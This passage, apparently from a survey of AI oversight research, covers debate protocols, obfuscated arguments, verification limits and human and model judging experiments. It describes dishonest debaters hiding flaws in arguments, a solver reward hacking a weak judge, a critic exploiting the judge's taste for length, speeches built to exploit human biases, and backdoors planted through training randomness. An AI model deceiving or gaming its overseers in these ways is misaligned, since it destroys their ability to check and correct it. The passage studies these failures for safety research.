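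The independence matters a great deal, though, because a predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred has learned this, R is at least one in a hundred. An appendix to the paper notes that, more generally, dangerous predictors may be much more common if training loss barely penalises the harmful mistakes.

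The argument about C is that training includes no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. But the theorem requires only that C be finite. If R is one in a billion and C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

### Which conditions can outsiders check?

A guarantee is of little use to overseers who must trust the system to know that the guarantee's conditions hold. Some of the conditions for Scientist AI can be checked without relying on the predictor's answers. An auditor can read the training code to see whether it rewards the effects of answers, and sample the data to see whether it presents people's claims as facts.

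Other conditions fail this test. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Their formal version of the rule against rewarding consequences is also "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", though they think developers could build it into the training objective. For the earlier bound, nobody can confirm that a list of theories includes the true one without already knowing a great deal about it. A long search that finds no dangerous predictors is encouraging, but as with any calibration, the dangerous ones may be those that testers can't recognise.

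The paper proposes a way to prove the conditions wrong. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. If they found many, R would not be small. Bengio and colleagues accept that finding few would not prove that R is small.

The theorem's definition of danger causes a further difficulty. A predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded answers would raise the odds of harm too much according to the ideal probabilities that follow from the data. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that leads people into it may count as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that many answers, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

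LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem gives no figure for that chance, and an overseer has no independent way to supply one. The objection therefore holds against the claim about probability, but not against the whole design, because an overseer can confirm that developers have removed one known cause of hidden goals. That is a reason to prefer such a predictor to one trained for approval, though a weaker reason than a proven limit on risk would be.

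LawZero also acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor. Agents are the most important of these exclusions because LawZero wants the predictor to guard them. An agent that proposes thousands of plans will tend to find ones whose risk the predictor underestimates, and Bengio and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

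### Judgement where instructions run out

Commercial developers already rely on a model's own judgement to some extent. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, and must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new section explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

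Anyone can read the Spec, but whether an action complies with it now depends more on what the model infers about a person's wishes. If an agent cancels a meeting because it infers that its user would want that, the user can reject the inference afterwards, but an outside overseer who hasn't seen the user's history with the agent can hardly judge it.

The Spec limits how far such inferences go. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should neither follow instructions only literally nor privately decide what somebody "really" wants. It may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision. The model must also support oversight, correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have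 obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, where the model's judgement matters. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

Coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is an extreme example of a criterion that no person could compute. Under this proposal, an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together.

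## What happens to debate when the debaters have limited computing power

Supporters of debate hope it will spare overseers from trusting criteria that only an AI can compute. But the judge learns of a flaw in Alice's argument only if Bob can find it. For their PSPACE result, Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters play perfectly. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that when debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can build an argument that both know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

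### Debates about physics

The researchers, including Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, used people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who knew physics well argued over a puzzle, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who knew little physics. The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

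To judge the debates in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, online workers had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who were attentive but would still need the debaters' help.

Free-form debates worked badly because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and change the subject. The researchers therefore made the debaters state separate claims and object to each other's, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. A debater who wanted to choose that claim had to give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will reach it and win those points back, while a dishonest debater who attacks an honest argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

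This rule fails if the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. In one test, Barnes played both sides of a dispute about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. The dishonest side argued that it does, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong and had a simpler argument based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, but couldn't say which step of the other argument was false. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so the dishonest side's argument counted as correct. A judge who compared the two arguments as wholes might have preferred the simpler one, but debate is supposed to work even when the judge can't do that.

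Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

### Why knowing that a flaw exists does not help

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with current methods, is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice then picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could find a factor by splitting the range at most about 2,000 times. Since nobody can feasibly factor the number, he can't always tell which claim is false.

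Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate. Bob can give a fairly short proof that his test works, and a judge might accept that a mistake in it should be easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. But their recipe also works where the two arguments look alike, and in its purest form it uses only logic.

Write P → Q for "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She chooses a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A → F. If both were right, F would follow. To defend these two claims she chooses two more uncertain statements, B and C, and makes four claims:

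1. B → A
2. (B → A) → A
3. C → (A → F)
4. (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

The first pair implies A and the second implies A → F. Exactly one of the four is false, but neither debater knows the facts that determine which one.

| The unknown facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B → A |
| A is false and B is false | (B → A) → A |
| A is true and C is true | C → (A → F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

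If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After twenty rounds she has more than a million claims, one of which is false, and Bob can only guess which. In a physics debate, she would choose statements that sound like ones an honest debater might make and that would help her case if the judge accepted them.

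The debate about counting primes has a similar weakness. Bob won it because he knew the true counts and could always pick a half that Alice had overstated. Suppose both debaters can only estimate the counts for large ranges, and Alice's total is eight too high. She can adjust her estimates so that each half looks equally overstated. Bob then has to choose at random, and each choice discards about half of the remaining errors. After ten splits, the chance that his remaining range still contains an error is at most about 1 in 128.

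A judge can't simply reject long arguments with many necessary steps, because an honest argument can also have many necessary steps once an expert has spelled it out for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano drew trees for two honest physics arguments, and each tree had about 30 nodes when less than half of it was filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on the final points. A person who checks one step will find it correct if the argument is honest, and almost always if it is obfuscated.

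A commenter on their report suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. Barnes replied that the debater's only reason may be a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that this approach makes things messy. She told Filan that a complicated argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable.

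The evidence that liars can do this reliably is limited. Barnes said in the same interview that her team hadn't robustly shown it by experiment. They had written several such arguments and judged that a debater with practice could get good at producing them. Still, the logical recipe shows that the difficulty isn't specific to physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. This requires the argument to be either small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are.

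### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocols described so far, Bob has to point to a flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), he only has to estimate how likely each step is to be right. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
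2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into subclaims, which decide the answer by an agreed rule.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction that Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference, on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
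5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they return to the second step.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses by comparing Bob's last probability with that verdict.

Each round is worth more points than the last, so an honest Alice who loses points early can win them back once Bob's estimates are checked against a human's verdict.

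Suppose a drug counts as effective if at least two of its three trials were sound, and all three were sound. Bob wants to deny that the drug is effective, so he gives it a 30 per cent chance. Alice says that is too low. If Bob then rates each trial 90 per cent likely to be sound, independently of the others, the rule implies a 97 per cent chance that the drug is effective, and Alice gains from the gap. To stay at 30 per cent, he has to leave a 70 per cent chance that two or more trials were unsound. That means at least 1.4 unsound trials on average, so he must rate at least one trial 47 per cent likely to be unsound. Alice picks that trial, a person finds it sound, and Bob is penalised for his error.

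Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right, and Alice has included one mistake that neither debater can find. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong one. These estimates are consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. Whichever step Alice picks, she knows no more about it than he does, so she no longer gains anything on average from the obfuscated argument.

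### Stability, and what the guarantee leaves out

Bob can give the same answer when all 100 steps are right. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so an honest Alice gains almost nothing by exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. If Bob is off by at most ε on every subclaim, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

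for some fairly small number ρ. In the drug example ρ is 1.5, since errors of 47 points are needed to shift the conclusion by 70. In the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

Over d rounds, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

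P(Alice is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. An Alice who always lies gets no more than η. Only the first result depends on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly write that they need it "only for usefulness, not safety": without it, true arguments may go unrewarded, but false ones still don't pay.

Whether it is safe to reject a true argument depends on what the argument supports. If Alice is defending a safe plan, the overseer loses only the plan's benefits. If she is warning that a plan is dangerous, and her only argument is unstable, the overseer may reject the warning. This is acceptable if the overseer refuses every plan that hasn't been shown to be safe, but an overseer who allows plans by default could then approve a dangerous one.

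The second result also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has, so developers can't run the procedure and would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good Bob. The proof's upper limit on this Bob's size also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

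The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

The first version of the theorem mistakenly measured stability by how likely each subclaim was given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a corrected version with all three as authors appeared in July 2026.

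### Barnes's reply

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the first version more plainly, and Barnes commented on it. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading, because anyone can avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. She had always thought the problem was how to distinguish those arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her 2020 report.

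Irving agreed with her and said the next step was to run more experiments with people and build question sets designed to expose obfuscation, because the studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should change most people's minds, even those who knew about obfuscated arguments. They disagreed partly because people had different beliefs beforehand. The theorem is real progress for someone who feared that a liar would always win, but Barnes was worried about the honest debater.

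She saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because the truth usually has a short, stable argument in its favour. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be. For example, a debater who understands number theory can quickly judge a proposed step in the proof of a primality test, but can't use that knowledge to tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

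Independent evidence makes an argument more stable, because the conclusion fails only if several pieces of evidence fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument under the original definition of stability. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent. Three newspaper reports may all rest on one witness, and Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open question whether people can recognise such cases.

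Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes debaters with similar abilities, preferably copies of one model, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or the information she was given. If Alice is much stronger, the guarantee fails.

### The 99 papers

The three researchers who had corrected the theorem also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains it through the example of Alice, an AI that does social science and wants to justify a statistical assumption. The agreed rule is that the assumption is acceptable if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

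Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If she is lying that a majority qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26 per cent, of finding a false one. Ten such checks would catch her at least about 95 per cent of the time.

If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single false claim is enough to overturn the majority. One random check would catch that claim only 2 per cent of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. The new protocol lets him object that the argument itself is too sensitive to individual errors. If he can show this, Alice loses, even if exactly 50 papers really support her.

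To measure sensitivity for any rule, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. Every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ in the stability condition. For the 66 papers, changing the conclusion requires reversing the answers for at least 17, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use the fraction two-thirds instead of whole papers.

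Bob also uses the weights to search, picking each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so the weights of those answers must total at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He can do this without knowing which answers are false, as long as he understands how the argument fits together.

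A full debate has several levels. Alice splits a claim and answers each subclaim, Bob checks the sensitivity and picks one, and Alice then splits that one. After d levels, a person judges a single simple claim, and Alice loses if her answer is wrong. The chance of following a falsehood through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. Checking every branch would take q^d judgements, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. The table compares three arguments, each with three levels of 99 subclaims.

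| What Alice says at each level | False answers if she is lying | Sensitivity, ρ | ρ³ | Every branch, q³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | At least 17 | 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | At least 1 | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 hold, and all are needed | At least 1 | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first row, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, so about 190 repetitions would catch her with 95 per cent probability. That is a lot of debates for one question, but far fewer than 970,299 judgements. The last row shows the obfuscated argument, for which choosing at random is no better than checking everything.

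Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee in two ways. Theirs holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. However, their guarantee covers only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debate conveys to the judge.

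Repeating the debate also exposes an honest Alice to more human mistakes, just as extra checks do with a single prover. If people get even 1 per cent of the final questions wrong, she would have about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Overseers would have to compare how often she loses with how often people err, which would take still more debates.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

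Li and colleagues also prove that the cost can't fall much below ρ^d if human judgement is a black box, meaning that Bob and the judge can learn what a person thinks only by asking. Suppose the two of them ask m questions in all. Then some other set of human answers would reverse the true conclusion, yet change the probability that they accept Alice's claim by at most

m / ρ^d

To be right 95 per cent of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is at least 58 questions.

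The argument about 50 papers shows why. If any one of the 50 could be false, someone who has checked ten knows nothing about the other 40. The result holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument, and Alice can send him any message she likes. However, it requires every question at the bottom of the argument to be different, and it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, needs just one human judgement here, but only because Bob looks through the entire argument.

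This is a serious limit for safety claims, because many are fragile. A program is free of dangerous bugs only if every part of it is, so an argument that goes through the parts one by one has the same form as the last row of the table. Engineers can sometimes change the system to allow a sturdier argument. If an accident requires at least two of three independent safeguards to fail, ρ is 1.5, as it was for the three drug trials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that Alice could supply enough reliable tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them.

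Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural because people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. That is sensible advice about evidence, but the truth may still depend on one detail, as in a close election or a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose having the debaters prove each mathematical subclaim in Lean and debate only the less exact ones. This does not help with fragile arguments about matters that nobody can formalise, such as whether any of a contract's 1,000 clauses is unfair.

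To handle those, a protocol would have to use information about human judgement beyond answers to individual questions. Shamir's single-prover method avoids the black-box limit, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt it to human judgement, since that would mean reading the code that produces people's opinions. A more modest model of human judgement might still help. If people who reject one study for lacking a control group reliably reject others for the same reason, Bob can learn about many studies from one answer instead of asking about each. The lower bound doesn't rule out a protocol that uses such patterns, but nobody has yet designed one that overcomes it.

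## Whether people can in practice check what they could not produce

The theorems about debate assume that a person can correctly answer the final, simple question, even if the AI systems have been arguing about something the person could never have worked out alone. This assumption rests on an older belief that checking work is easier than doing it. Researchers were arguing about that belief well before they had much evidence on how people judge AI.

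### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the belief that people can check what they could not produce in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He notes that football fans can tell which side is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. His most precise example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the accepted papers were correct.

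Leike admitted exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims. He also warned that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. An AI could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. If the code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be quicker than finding the flaw.

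One of Leike's arguments drew on the belief, held by most computer science theorists, that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief amounts to saying that checking is easier than producing wherever checking is easy. As a counterexample, he pointed out that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

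A commenter replied that nobody has to accept every program. If you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't understand, you can send it back and ask for a plainer one. The counterargument was that a hostile author would look for programs that only seem plain. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If the penalty for missing one were death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review.

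The commenter then made a narrower claim, that it is usually easy to confirm a security hole somebody has pointed out, even though it is very hard to confirm that code has none. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Another participant asked how this would help, since fixing one reported problem after another never shows that none are left. Being able to confirm reported flaws helps if somebody capable has searched hard and would have reported any flaw they found. Debate is meant to provide such a searcher, but the search fails when arguments are obfuscated.

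Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't check the most important plans even with such help. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he considers a "pivotal act", an action decisive enough to remove the danger from other AI systems. He argues that if people can't already carry one out, the AI's plan must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out what the plan will do. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

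Paul Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his view, experience in research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on one decisive act. He argues that AI systems could each reduce the risk a little by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting fixes.

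The air conditioner example supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky, because someone from the thirteenth century couldn't check the design but could switch the machine on and feel the cold air. Most of the experience Christiano appeals to comes from fields where people can try things out, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about plans that nobody can safely try first. How easily people can check work may also vary within a field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith treats the difficulty of evaluating alignment research as a possible barrier to automating it, and in a talk on the same topic he said that some parts of it seem easier to evaluate than others.

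### Experiments that hid a text from the judge

Several early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue over the answers for one or two turns and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story defended different answers to a question about it before a judge who hadn't read it. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations.

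After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of p after t extra rounds scored

log₂ p − 0.05t

Moving from 80 to 90 per cent on the right answer was therefore worth about three more rounds.

Judges started out close to guessing, but after a debate between humans they were right 84 per cent of the time. They were right 74 per cent of the time with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can ask questions. The researchers had picked questions that every careful reader of the story got right, so debate closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and reading the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

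The judges' mistakes gave some reason to expect debate to work better with more skilful debaters. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A more skilful consultant would presumably do this more often.

Experiments with AI debaters in 2024 mostly fitted this expectation, as long as the story was hidden from the judges. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a consultancy experiment with the opposite result, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

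In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to debate itself, favouring speeches that convinced a judge model. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, brought no such gain. But most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants arguing for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge seems to have benefited more from reading both sides than from the rebuttals.

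Hiding a story is a convenient way to keep a judge ignorant, but it poorly imitates overseeing a superior AI, because the judge could understand the story if they read it. One quotation can settle the question, and with enough rounds the debaters could quote the whole text. Quoting more of a proof won't help an overseer who can already see every line but doesn't know what a free functor is. The QuALITY experiments are therefore good evidence that rival debaters bring out facts a judge needs, but much weaker evidence that a judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

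### Judges who see everything but are less capable

Debate looked less useful when nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and others (2024) gave weak model judges problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate does help. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic. Because the strong model always argued for its own answer, this was a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy, where the expert argues for a wrong answer half the time by design. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, a score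 out of 100 that weights identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones equally.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
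| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash solves only one puzzle in eight, so its improvement is direct evidence that a judge can get better at checking work it mostly couldn't produce. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. An objection is easy to test if it gives an input on which the code fails. In the two pairings with no gain, judges did much less of their own checking after a critique. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference.

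The weakest judges may do better when two AIs work through their disagreement together than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this cooperative format beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average with the weakest judge, but did about three points worse than debate with stronger judges.

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does, because the debaters can learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent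 instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate made up about 45 per cent of the difference between that result and the peak without a critic.

Staying near the peak is the more useful result, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which can leave too little room for a good objection. They think that without such limits, debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge in training.

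### People as judges

Model judges are easy to study on competition mathematics because it has an answer key, but the case for debate depends on how well people judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream views, 8.6 per cent switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9 per cent after consultancy.

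In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, knew more than the judges but had no secret text to quote from. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

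Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and even 57.6 per cent is too low for an overseer to rely on when approving dangerous plans. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right three-quarters of the time, but only 28 per cent of verdicts were that confident. An overseer could act only on those verdicts, but would then have to refuse most plans.

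Debate's effect on model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help it too.

People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. Rewriting one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit common biases moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Speaking order made a larger difference. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues told the models to use such styles and kept only debates in which the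 style had swayed at least one AI judge, so their result shows that people are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often a trained debater would find the weakness. Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critic suggests that a debater could find it quickly in training.

### Could these experiments have caught an obfuscated argument?

An obfuscated argument could hardly arise in the QuALITY experiments, because the honest debater could find the flaw. That debater had the story, and the researchers had chosen questions that careful readers get right, so the story contained evidence to quote. When a consultant obscured a passage, an opponent who had read the story could have quoted it.

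The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment were too short for obfuscated arguments to develop. A debater with 300 words can't build an argument of a million steps, or even the thirty or so that Barnes and Christiano counted in honest physics arguments. Competition mathematics comes closer to the problem, since a critic may be sure that an answer is wrong without finding the faulty line. But the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could win by deriving a different one. None of these results is evidence that obfuscated arguments are rare.

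A better test would use problems with known answers on which the debaters can sense an error but not locate it. It would let the dishonest side practise. It would also need judges who can see the whole problem, so that a quotation couldn't settle the debate.

### Combining human and AI judgement

Overseers could have people and an AI judge the same cases and use whichever is more reliable on each, instead of having AIs argue before a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured how much this could help. In the study, 416 people gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The study compared the most common answer among three people with Claude Sonnet's answer.

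| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and the AI on 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. People's mistakes also overlapped less with a model's than another model's did, so a person complemented an AI better than a second AI did.

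However, the researchers did not find a good way to choose between the person and the AI. They tried 260 combinations of settings for using measures of confidence to decide when to follow each. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below always using the better of the two.

Giving people AI help caused a different problem by making them less accurate on questions the AI got wrong. In one method, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent, but it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone and rose on those it got right. In a second method, Gemini divided up the task and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent, with a similar loss on the questions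 Gemini got wrong. People's recognition of detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with the first method and 84.9 with the second.

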